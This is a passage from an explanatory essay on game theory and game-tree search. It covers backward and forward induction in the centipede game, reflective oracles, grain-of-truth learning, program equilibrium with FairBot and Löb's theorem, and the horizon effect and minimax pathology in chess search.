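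Common knowledge includes further layers, and Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued that adding one of them makes the reasoning break down, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If Bob also knows everything that Ann knows, he can work out that she will stop at turn 1. If she continues instead, at least one of the things he thought he knew is false. But the argument for stopping at turn 1 depends on what Bob would do at turn 2, after she has surprised him by continuing.

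In the backward-induction paradox, players use their confidence in each other's rationality to predict what would follow a move that should reduce that confidence.

### What Bob should think when Ann continues

In lecture slides on a similar three-turn game, Pacuit and Roy offer two explanations for why the first player, Ann, might continue. She may doubt that her opponent, Bob, is rational or that he expects her to choose sensibly later, or she may have made a mistake. In both cases, rationality is no longer common knowledge.

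These explanations give Bob different reasons to act. If he stops at turn 2, he gets 2. If he continues, he gets 1 if Ann stops at turn 3, and 4 if she continues again and he then stops. Let $p$ be the probability that she continues again. Bob should continue if

$$4p+(1-p)>2,\qquad\text{that is, if } p>\tfrac13$$

Ann's choice at turn 1 has the same threshold. Stopping earns her 1, while continuing earns her 3 if Bob continues at turn 2 and nothing if he stops. If she thinks the chance that he will continue is more than a third, she expects to earn more by continuing, even though she plans to stop at turn 3.

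In 1987, Ken Binmore questioned whether rational players would keep to backward induction after someone had departed from it, and he later wrote that he believed most people now accepted his claim that such players would not necessarily do so. Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, objected that the backward-induction argument requires players to believe they will still be rational in later rounds, and that nothing justifies this belief. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argued that rationality cannot remain common belief throughout every possible play of a game. Departing from the backward-induction plan can then be rational, even if everyone initially believed in everyone's rationality.

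*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) replies to Pettit and Sugden by weakening the argument's premise. In this version, the players do not have to believe that they will be rational later, as long as they do not believe that they will be irrational. The weaker premise may be easier to accept at the start of a game, but a player who has just seen an apparently irrational move has some reason to doubt even that.

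The queen-sacrifice calculation can show how much Ann's move should change Bob's mind. Suppose Bob initially thinks there is a 5% chance that Ann always continues. Any other player in her place would continue at turn 1 only 2% of the time, and would stop at turn 3. After Ann continues at turn 1, the chance that she always continues is $0.05/0.069$, about 72%. This is well above one third, so Bob should continue too.

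But if Bob reasons this way, an ordinary Ann can earn 3 instead of 1 by continuing once and then stopping. Suppose ordinary players notice this and continue 30% of the time at turn 1. When Bob sees Ann continue, the chance that she is a player who always continues is only about 15%, so he should stop. If ordinary players continue more than about 10.5% of the time, Ann's move is too weak as evidence for Bob to continue as well.

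So the meaning of Ann's move depends on how she expects Bob to interpret it. Likewise, if an opponent knows that the searcher declines pieces that look like bait, it can leave its queen open to capture without setting a trap.

### Aumann's defence

Aumann's theorem concerns what the players know at the start of play. In his 1995 model, Bob's plan for turn 2 must be rational, although the players already know they will never reach that turn. The plan describes what he would do if Ann continued, but it is judged by what he knows before she moves.

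Robert Stalnaker instead judged the choice at each position by what the players would believe if they found themselves there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-turn game, devised by Joseph Halpern to illustrate Stalnaker's result, in which the backward-induction solution is for both players to continue to the end, where each gets 3. In one consistent model of this game, the first player nevertheless stops immediately. She knows that if she continued, the second player would stop, because her move would surprise him and leave him unsure whether she would make the right choice at turn 3. Every choice is rational given the beliefs of the player making it, and this is common knowledge at the start.

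Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, rejected the objection that a deviation undermines the argument, and then showed that the centipede game does not need the disputed assumption, because players only have to be rational at turns they actually reach. He looked for the last turn that play could reach if this limited rationality is common knowledge at the start. It cannot be turn 4, because Bob would stop there, and Ann would have known this at turn 3 and stopped first. It cannot be turn 3, because Bob would then have stopped at turn 2, and it cannot be turn 2, because Ann would have stopped at turn 1, so play never gets past turn 1.

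This proof shows that Ann will not continue if the assumption holds, but not what Bob would think if she did. Binmore and Reny ask what follows once she has continued. A player in a real game needs an answer, because opponents make unexpected moves.

One common answer is that Bob ignores the past and assumes that everyone will be rational from now on, so he stops at turn 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this acceptable after a single deviation but less convincing when deviations are frequent or systematic. Depth-limited minimax also ignores the past, since it starts a fresh search at every turn and keeps no record of earlier unexpected moves.

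### Forward induction

*Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010) defines forward induction as looking for a plausible reason for the opponent's past choices and using that reason to predict the opponent's next ones.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi made this precise with the idea of strong belief. A player strongly believes something if they are certain of it at the start and remain certain as long as the evidence does not contradict it. If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, he treats a surprising move as rational whenever some belief of hers could make it so. Under their full rule, the best-rationalization principle, he credits her with the most sophisticated reasoning that fits what she has done.

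In the short centipede game, this rule eliminates plans in four rounds:

| Round | Plan eliminated | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob continues at turn 4 | He gets 3 instead of 4 |
| 2 | Ann continues at both of her turns | She expects a rational Bob to stop at turn 4 |
| 3 | Bob continues at turn 2 | He takes Ann's move as a plan to stop at turn 3 |
| 4 | Ann continues at turn 1 | She expects Bob to stop at turn 2 |

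Ann stops at once, as in backward induction. But if she continued, Bob would now infer that she hoped he would continue too, so that she could stop at turn 3 and collect 3. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that the two methods lead to the same outcome in every finite game of perfect information in which no player is indifferent between two endings.

The methods can still disagree about what a player should do after a surprise. Battigalli and Siniscalchi take an example from Reny with the same four turns but different payoffs:

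| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at turn 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at turn 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at turn 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at turn 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

Suppose Ann continues at turn 1. By backward induction, Bob should expect her to stop at turn 3, so he stops at turn 2. But Ann has just given up a certain 3, and stopping at turn 3 would earn her only 2. Only the last ending, which pays her 4, is better for her than stopping at turn 1. Forward induction therefore leads Bob to expect her to continue at turn 3. He continues at turn 2 and stops at turn 4, which earns him 3 instead of 2.

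Bob learns this from the payoff Ann passed up. In the original game she gave up only 1, which a plan to stop at turn 3 could explain. Her move is the same in both games, just as the queen offer was the same in both chess positions, and its meaning again depends on the alternatives.

The conclusion also depends on which explanations a player considers. In another of Battigalli and Siniscalchi's examples, the first player can take a guaranteed payoff or enter a game in which both players move at the same time. One of her two moves in that game leaves her worse off than staying out, whatever the opponent does, so an opponent who sees her enter and thinks she is rational should expect the other move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi then exclude from the model any rational player who would enter. If she enters now, the opponent concludes that she is irrational and may expect either move, so staying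 out becomes reasonable for her. A chess player that considers only the tactics it can see makes a similar error when it dismisses every sacrifice it can't explain as a blunder.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi call the assumptions behind the best-rationalization principle rather strong, and they do not claim that forward induction is always the right way to revise beliefs. In chess, a player who followed the principle would treat the offered queen as a trap whenever a trap was possible, even when the opponent was losing and the chance of a trap was only 14%. A player using Bayes' rule can weigh cleverness against carelessness, but needs estimates of how common each is.

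### Scoring a position by how the players reached it

Nobody has turned Ngo's proposal into a practical search method. The queen example assumed a 2% or 30% chance that an opponent without a trap would offer the queen. A program would have to calculate this chance from the opponent's other moves, so it would need to know how good those moves looked to the opponent. The value of each move depends on later choices, which are also evidence about what the players know.

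Ordinary minimax scores a position using only the positions below it. A conditional value also depends on the positions above it, where the opponent rejected other moves, and on the other branches from those positions. Ngo notes that every such estimate depends on every other part of the game tree.

Conditional values would also require a program to score lines of play rather than positions, and chess has far more lines than positions. When two orders of moves lead to the same position, a minimax program can reuse the position's score. With conditional values it could not safely do so, because the opponent may have passed up a strong alternative in one order but not in the other.

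A program with enough computing power to handle all this could instead search the game to the end, without guessing the opponent's intentions. Ngo therefore looks for an approach that needs less computation. He suggests starting from positions whose values hardly depend on how the players reached them, such as a checkmate in one, and using them to improve the estimates for less certain positions. A program might also record a range for each position, such as a 45–65% chance of winning, instead of a single number. He does not yet know how to measure an estimate's reliability or relate it to the opponent's skill.

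In Go, players sometimes get this information by asking for it. A probing move threatens an area that the opponent seems to control, and the opponent should answer differently depending on how secure it thinks the area is. The reply is evidence about the opponent's own estimate, although an opponent who recognizes the probe can choose a reply that misleads.

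## Agents that contain models of each other

Suppose the opponent has left a queen open to capture. Whether the searcher should take it depends on how the opponent thinks the searcher reasons, which depends on how the searcher thinks the opponent reasons. M* ends this chain after a fixed number of levels, whereas in full reflective reasoning it has no end. Each player's model of the opponent then includes the opponent's model of the player, and all these models are correct.

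One argument for letting agents contain models of each other is that a player who reasons to a fixed depth is always wrong about an opponent who uses the same method. A four-ply searcher treats an exact copy of itself as a three-ply searcher, and an M* player with three levels of nested models treats its copy as a player with two. Programs that learn during play have a similar problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that algorithms designed to anticipate how other agents learn often assume that those agents don't do the same.

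*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from a different objection, that game theory begins with a list of players and treats them as special, although real players are physical objects like rocks and clouds. A reasoner that can predict its surroundings should be able to predict the players in them in the same way. Some of those players are predicting the reasoner, so a complete description of the surroundings must also describe the reasoner.

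### Two perfect predictors

Suppose that both players in matching pennies are computer programs that use no random numbers and have unlimited time and a copy of each other's code. Suppose also that each one correctly predicts the other's choice and picks the winning side. Whichever sides they show, one program loses, and it could have won by showing the other side. It must have predicted wrongly or failed to pick the winning side, which contradicts the assumption. So the programs cannot both predict correctly and act on their predictions to win.

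This is an example of diagonalisation, which refutes a supposedly perfect predictor by building a program that does the opposite of the prediction. If the two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, they never finish, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on.

Binmore described the obstacle in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He imagined machines that exchange their code before a game, and argued that such a machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also playing the game. More computing power would not help. Even a program with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish, cannot in general predict another program with the same oracle.

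Players who meet many times might instead try to learn each other's habits. Two impossibility results limit how well this can work, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise both. John Nachbar, in papers of 1997 and 2005, studied infinitely repeated games such as matching pennies, where no move is best against everything and each player would rather see the other's move first. He proved that no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

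- Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- The class contains simple variations of its own strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic one that only picks moves to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.
- Each player has a strategy in the class that is nearly a best response.

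Matching pennies shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the first player, who wants a match, follows a deterministic plan. The second player can win every round by following a simple variation of that plan that always shows the opposite side. If the first player could learn to predict this, it would change its choices and stop losing, so the original plan would not be a best response to what it had learned.

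Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) changed the payoffs of a game by small random amounts and proved that, with probability one, rational players then fail to learn to predict each other and do not converge to a Nash equilibrium. A rational player randomises only between options that look exactly equally good, and after the random change its options almost never do. Each player therefore follows a deterministic plan, which the other player would exploit if it could predict it. So at least one of them is predicting badly or not responding to its predictions.

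### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by having players predict probabilities instead of moves. They imagine programs that can toss coins and consult a shared oracle, a device that answers yes-or-no questions. Each question is whether a given program $M$, which always finishes with output 0 or 1, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number $p$. Since $M$ may consult the oracle too, some questions are indirectly about the oracle's own answers.

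The oracle is reflective if it follows this rule:

$$\Pr(\text{yes})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M \text{ outputs 1 with probability above } p\\ 0 & \text{if } M \text{ outputs 1 with probability below } p\\ \text{any value from 0 to 1} & \text{if the probability is exactly } p\end{cases}$$

The last line makes the rule consistent. Consider a program $L$ that queries the oracle about whether $L$ will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because $L$ would then always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because $L$ would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, $L$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows any answer. Nobody can use the oracle to predict what $L$ will output on a particular run, because the oracle randomises afresh for each query.

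The rule also has to hold for every program at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible by starting with a table that lists the probability of a yes for every question and the probability of a 1 for every program. They assume the table is correct and derive a new one from it, using the oracle's rule for the answers and the programs' instructions for the outputs. Where the rule leaves an answer open, several new tables are possible. A reflective oracle corresponds to a fixed point, which is a table that is among the new tables derived from it. Its predictions and choices still hold when every player knows them and responds to them. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such table exists.

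The proof depends on the oracle's freedom to randomise. If the oracle answers yes to $L$'s question with probability $q$, then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$, so the correct answer is yes when $q$ is below 1/2 and no when it is above. Without the third line of the rule, the correct probability of a yes would jump from 1 to 0 at $q = 1/2$ and would never equal $q$. The third line allows any probability of a yes when $q = 1/2$, so the oracle can satisfy the rule by answering yes with probability 1/2.

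A player with two possible moves can use the oracle to choose between them. Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the expected payoffs of the two moves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player writes a helper program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when the first move is better. The player asks the oracle whether the helper outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and plays the first move after a yes and the second after a no. The helper contains the opponent's program, which asks about a helper that contains the player. This does not cause an infinite loop, because each player's program only asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer.

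In matching pennies, a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. The first player shows heads with probability $x$, and the second with probability $y$.

| Player | Payoff of heads | Payoff of tails | Probability that the helper outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (wants a match) | $y$ | $1-y$ | $y$ |
| Second (wants a difference) | $1-x$ | $x$ | $1-x$ |

If $y$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to return yes to the first player, so $x$ would be 1. The second player's helper would then never output 1, so the oracle would have to return no to the second player and $y$ would be 0, a contradiction. A $y$ below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so $y$ is 1/2. The same argument shows that $x$ is 1/2. Both players therefore choose heads and tails with equal probability, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

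Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. The oracle may randomise between two moves only if they are equally good, so every move a player might make is a best response. A player with more than two moves compares the first two, then compares the chosen move with the third, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes, an oracle could produce the 40–40–20 mixture by choosing evenly between rock and paper, then choosing scissors over the selected move one time in five.

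### A prior with a grain of truth

In this construction, players know which program they are facing; otherwise they would have to learn. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that learning can lead to equilibrium in infinitely repeated games where players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. If every prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others are really using, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

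Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because the other players are also playing best responses to their own priors, and the player must consider those best responses possible.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever probabilities the players assign to these strategies, a best response is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. A learner usually has to be more sophisticated than the strategies it is learning about, so its own strategy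 is not one of them. Adding that strategy changes the other player's best response, which then has to be added too.

Leike and colleagues solve this by considering every strategy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. Some programs never choose a move, and the oracle supplies the missing probabilities for them. The resulting class contains the prior-weighted average of all its strategies and a best response to that average. A learner who considers the whole class therefore considers learners like itself. The class also includes every ordinary computer program, such as a depth-limited searcher of any depth.

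Such a learner does not have to play an equilibrium strategy from the start. As Wyeth and colleagues note, a Bayesian player who has seen an opponent usually choose rock might choose paper. In theory, this gives reflective learning an advantage over fixed equilibrium play against weak opponents. The learner approaches equilibrium later, and only if the other players are learning in the same way.

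The class avoids Nachbar's result because it does not meet his third condition. For example, it contains a strategy that goes through the list of all programs, one per round. In each round, the strategy queries the oracle for the side that the next program is more likely to show, then shows the other side. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so this strategy is certain to differ from each one at least once.

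Foster and Young's result does not apply either, because it requires payoffs that can be any real number, and most real numbers are not computable. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can make two moves look exactly equally good by how it fills in the missing probabilities. This explanation is less convincing for real players, who have no oracle to create exact ties.

A reflective oracle is not computable, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can keep producing guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. The program works on the first $k$ questions, with answers rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks that the answers are consistent with the results so far. It then increases $k$ by one and extends the answers, changing earlier ones if no extension works.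 Each rounded answer changes only a finite number of times. One can stop the program at any point and use its current guesses, but nobody can tell how accurate they are.

Learning is harder when players do not know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in matching pennies who are each convinced that departing from a set routine will leave them with nothing forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and wins two-thirds of the rounds. The other always shows heads. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither dares to deviate, so they never learn that their fears are false. They do not reach an equilibrium, even though both have a grain of truth.

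Thompson sampling fixes this by making players explore. A player picks a hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that players who do this approach equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules at first. They may still play badly in situations that never came up during learning.

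Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that it did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their paper states and proves one for repeated games with known rules, and drops the requirement that players know the others to be Bayesian. In matching pennies, play approaches the even mixture, at least when players care much more about the current round than about later ones. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response and no reason to prefer randomising.

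### Players who predict themselves

These players predict their opponents but treat their own choice as separate from the world they are predicting. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

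This matters most in games that are not zero-sum. Suppose two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma once, with these payoffs for each player:

| Player's move | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and earn 1. But if a program knows that its copy will make the same choice, it can expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If the other player is only similar and makes the same choice with probability $q$, then on average cooperating earns $2q$ and defecting earns $q+3(1-q)$, so cooperating is better when $q>3/4$.

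Many decision theorists reject this argument because one player's choice does not cause the other's. They think a player should hold the other's probabilities fixed and compare the consequences of each move, as Fallenstein and colleagues' players do. Meulemans and colleagues defend the argument when the agents are part of the world they predict. They also argue that a prior that favours simple hypotheses makes similar agents likely, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

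They prove that their agents, if they have a grain of truth, approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, including those about how its choice relates to the choices of others. To provide the grain of truth, they construct an alternative to reflective oracles, a prediction method that can make predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same method. Players that model each other correctly therefore do not necessarily reach a Nash equilibrium, because the result also depends on what the players infer about each other from their own choices.

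### Programs that read each other's code

Players can also use each other's code without an oracle. In a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then chooses a move, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. The central example, for the prisoner's dilemma, is a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and a player who submits anything else faces defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this example to earlier work by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee.

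Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot and object that it defects even against a program that differs from it only in a trivial detail of the code. They prefer FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. If those axioms prove only true statements, no program can take advantage of FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return.

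When FairBot meets a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, settles the matter. It concerns formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs. Write $\Box P$ for the statement that the system contains a proof of $P$. The theorem says that

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P\to P,\text{ then it proves } P.$$

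Let $P$ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof of $P$, then FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes $P$ true. The formal system can check this from FairBot's code, so it proves $\Box P\to P$. By Löb's theorem it also proves $P$, so both copies find the proof and cooperate. The two programs do not need identical code, and Barasz and colleagues show that the argument works even for versions of FairBot that use different formal systems.

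*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to derive a program equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because no player can earn more than 2 against FairBot. Earning 3 would require defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and earn 3. PrudentBot corrects this by requiring a second proof, in a slightly stronger formal system, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

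| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against an exact copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | defects | defects | cooperates | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

The second proof is necessary because FairBot and a program that always cooperates both cooperate with PrudentBot, so proving that they cooperate doesn't distinguish them. PrudentBot can tell them apart by checking how they act toward a third program.

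### Why minimax cannot represent such opponents

In minimax, the opponent's reply to a move depends only on the scores below the resulting position, not on how the searcher chooses moves. Minimax therefore cannot model an opponent like FairBot, whose reply could change if the searcher were a different kind of player.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the worst result is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so a player who maximizes its worst-case result defects. FairBot cannot prove that this player cooperates, so it defects too, and both earn 1. Search with a simple opponent model does no better. It treats the predicted reply as fixed, and defecting earns more against either reply, so it also defects.

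The gap is smaller in two-player zero-sum games, for which programmers designed minimax. Each player can submit a program that ignores the other's code and plays a security strategy. As long as neither program can see the other's random numbers in advance, no program equilibrium can then give either player more than the value of the game. A depth-limited chess program has no security strategy to play, so an opponent who reads its code may still find a way to beat it.

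### The cost of the constructions

Finding the minimax value of chess would take an impractically long but finite calculation, whereas no finite calculation can answer every question that a reflective oracle answers. The oracle is only limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate it with answers that eventually settle but never signals that they are final. This is a weaker guarantee than a large but finite running time.

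A player who needs only a few answers from the oracle may be able to compute them. Suppose there are $n$ questions, and the programs in them consult the oracle at most $B$ times each and ask only questions from the same set. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn these questions into an ordinary game with $n(2B+1)$ players, whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers. Ten questions with at most two consultations each would require a 50-player game. Computing the answers this way means finding an equilibrium, which is what the player wanted the oracle for.

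A finite version of FairBot searches all proofs up to some length and cooperates if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues note that this works if the limit is high enough, although the computation may be intractably long. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) is about cooperation between agents with such limits. Other designs use less computation and avoid the endless regress by simulating the opponent with a random chance of stopping at each level.

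Defenders of these constructions do not offer them as practical methods. Barasz and colleagues write that their theorems show only that a more advanced approach to decisions is possible. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their players to the perfect Bayesian reasoner of economics, which is also unrealistic but useful as a first approximation. A model with unlimited computing power can help show which features of real players come from their limits and which come from being part of the world they reason about. This defence of the theory is reasonable, but a programmer would also need to know how far a limited player falls short of the ideal, and none of these theorems gives a useful estimate.

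### Which equilibrium the players reach

Reflective reasoning may also leave several outcomes open. The two drivers on a narrow road, for example, are safe if both keep left or both keep right. If a safe passage counts as 1 and a collision as 0, each driver's question to the oracle is whether the other is more likely than not to keep left. The oracle has three consistent sets of answers. It can answer yes to both drivers, so both keep left, or no to both, so both keep right, or it can answer each at random with equal probability, in which case they collide half the time. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

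The players reach the same equilibrium because they share an oracle, which serves as a convention that the theory does not explain. If one driver's oracle returns "left" and the other's returns "right", each driver has consistent beliefs, but they collide. Wyeth and colleagues agree that the shared oracle is hard to justify, but suggest that it might be a reasonable assumption for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

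Programs that look for proofs are less ambiguous, but their design determines which outcome they reach. FairBot cooperates with its copy because it looks for a proof of cooperation. If a program instead defects only when it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it both defect, because by Löb's theorem they prove that they will. This happens even though the rule also seems friendly. Barasz and colleagues write that in games with several good outcomes, such as dividing a prize, programs like FairBot turn the game into a bargaining problem without solving it.

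Barasz and colleagues also found no natural sense in which one program is best, because for any program, someone could write another that defects only against it and cooperates with every other program. They argue that such spiteful programs are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have not turned this into a theorem.

In two-player zero-sum games, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium, so the players do not need to share an oracle. They also do not need to model each other to secure the value of the game. A reflective player can get more than that value only if its opponent makes mistakes and it learns what they are.

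## Whether looking further ahead improves play

Thompson's tournament between versions of Belle suggests that deeper search improves play in chess. Searching to the end of the game gives perfect play, but short of that, an extra ply leads to a worse choice in some positions, and in some games deeper search makes decisions worse on average.

### The horizon effect

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and chess champion, named the horizon effect in the 1970s. The rook capture in the earlier section, which a searcher plans but never makes, is one form of it. In the other form, a searcher about to lose something delays the loss past the depth limit, then scores the position as if it had avoided the loss.

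Suppose White has a trapped bishop, worth three pawns, that Black threatens to capture next turn and White cannot save. White can twice push a pawn to attack Black's queen, and each time Black has to take the pawn, which leaves the bishop where it was. The searcher plays White and counts only pieces.

| White's search depth | Score of a quiet move | Score of offering a pawn | White's choice | Pawns' worth lost in the end |
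|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | −3 | −1 | offer a pawn | 5 |
| 4 plies | −3 | −2 | offer a pawn | 4 |
| 6 plies | −3 | −4 | quiet move | 3 |

With a two-ply search, White sees the loss of the first pawn but not of the bishop. On the next turn the same calculation favours offering the second pawn, and White then loses the bishop anyway. With a four-ply search, White expects to offer both pawns and keep the bishop, and notices the mistake a turn later, after losing one pawn. White needs a six-ply search to see that the bishop is lost in every line. With $k$ delaying moves available, seeing this takes $2k+2$ plies.

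A one-ply search would have scored every move the same here, so it might have made a quiet move and lost only the bishop. The two-ply search can therefore do worse than a search too shallow to detect the threat.

Quiescence search, which follows captures past the depth limit, does not solve this example at two plies. After Black takes the first pawn, White is to move and has nothing to capture. The usual rule lets a player with no good capture stop and accept the current score, so the search never reaches Black's threat to the bishop. More generally, Kaindl writes that capture search handles simple exchanges well, but that positions are harder when the player to move has a piece at risk, and harder still when several are.

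Selective extensions go further by searching certain lines more deeply than others, usually those with forcing moves such as checks, recaptures and major threats. If the pawn offers and Black's replies did not count toward the depth limit, even the two-ply search would find the loss of the bishop. The programmers of Deep Blue's forerunners developed singular extensions, which search more deeply after any move that scores much better than all the alternatives and so do not need a list of forcing moves.

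These remedies depend on recognising which lines deserve more depth. Neither helps when a player delays a loss with quiet moves that don't look forcing. Extensions also take time, so the program searches less deeply elsewhere. The horizon effect is therefore more a reason to search the right lines deeper than an argument against depth. Lookahead pathology is a more serious objection, because it can make deeper search worse on average.

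### How minimax can multiply errors

In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found classes of games in which searching deeper consistently led to worse decisions, according to *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018). Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko quote an early description of the result as "disappointing", since the analysis was supposed to show that backing up scores reduced the probability of error.

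The mechanism needs only two legal moves per position and two possible results, a win or a loss. Suppose the evaluation function gives the wrong result with probability $e$, independently for each position. Zuckerman and colleagues compare evaluating a position directly with searching one ply below it:

| Moves that really win | True result for the player to move | Chance that a one-ply search is wrong | With $e$ = 10% |
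|---|---|---|---|
| Both | win | $e^2$ | 1% |
| One | win | $e(1-e)$ | 9% |
| Neither | loss | $1-(1-e)^2$ | 19% |

Direct evaluation is wrong 10% of the time in every row. Searching reduces the error if the player to move has a winning move, and nearly doubles it if there is none. In a lost position, the search is right only if it scores both moves correctly, because it takes the maximum, so a single overrated move makes the position look won.

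To follow the errors through a deeper search, suppose that every won position has exactly one winning move. Let $x_d$ be the chance that a search of $d$ plies misjudges a position that is lost for the player to move, and $y_d$ the chance that it misjudges a won one. Both start at $e$. A winning move leaves the opponent in a lost position and a losing move leaves the opponent in a won one, so

$$x_{d+1}=1-(1-y_d)^2,\qquad y_{d+1}=x_d\,(1-y_d)$$

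A searcher choosing between a winning and a losing move, who tosses a coin when the two scores are equal, picks the losing move with probability $\tfrac12(x_d+y_d)$. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) gives the same formula for two-move games. Starting from $e$ = 10%, the error grows as follows, where the depth includes the searcher's own move:

| Search depth | Misjudges a lost position | Misjudges a won position | Picks the losing move |
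|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 plies | 19% | 9% | 14% |
| 3 plies | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 plies | 32% | 14% | 23% |
| 6 plies | 47% | 19% | 33% |
| 8 plies | 61% | 22% | 41% |

A searcher that looks far enough ahead does no better than a coin toss. The search eventually returns nearly the same score for every position at a given depth, whatever the position's true value, so the scores carry no information about which move wins.

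This is consistent with the earlier bound, under which a searcher whose scores are never off by more than $\varepsilon$ loses at most $2\varepsilon$. That bound limits only the size of the largest error, so minimax can still make large errors more frequent. When the only scores are win and loss, every error is as large as possible.

The searcher in the table could be misled by its own scores even if it knew exactly how the opponent chooses.

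### A game built from random squares

Judea Pearl devised a board-splitting game that has this property. The board is a grid of ones and zeros. The first player cuts it vertically and keeps one half, the second does the same horizontally with what remains, and they alternate until one square is left. The last player to move wins if that square holds a one. In the version called a P-game, each square's value is random.

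Zuckerman and colleagues tested minimax on P-games that lasted 11 turns, using an evaluation function based on the share of winning squares left on the board. Deepening the search to seven plies reduced minimax's correct decisions by about 10%. At 11 plies minimax was always correct, because the search reached the end of the game. So in these games, a deeper search may lead to worse decisions if it stops before the end. Kaindl notes that Nau found no such pathology on the smallest boards, where games last at most seven turns.

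Nau also built N-games, which have the same rules but a different kind of board. Each branch of the game tree gets a value of +1 or −1 at random, and each final square depends on the sum of the values along the branches leading to it. Two positions that follow from the same earlier position share most of those branches, so they tend to be good for the same player. In N-games, deeper search does not make decisions worse.

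### Similar neighbours

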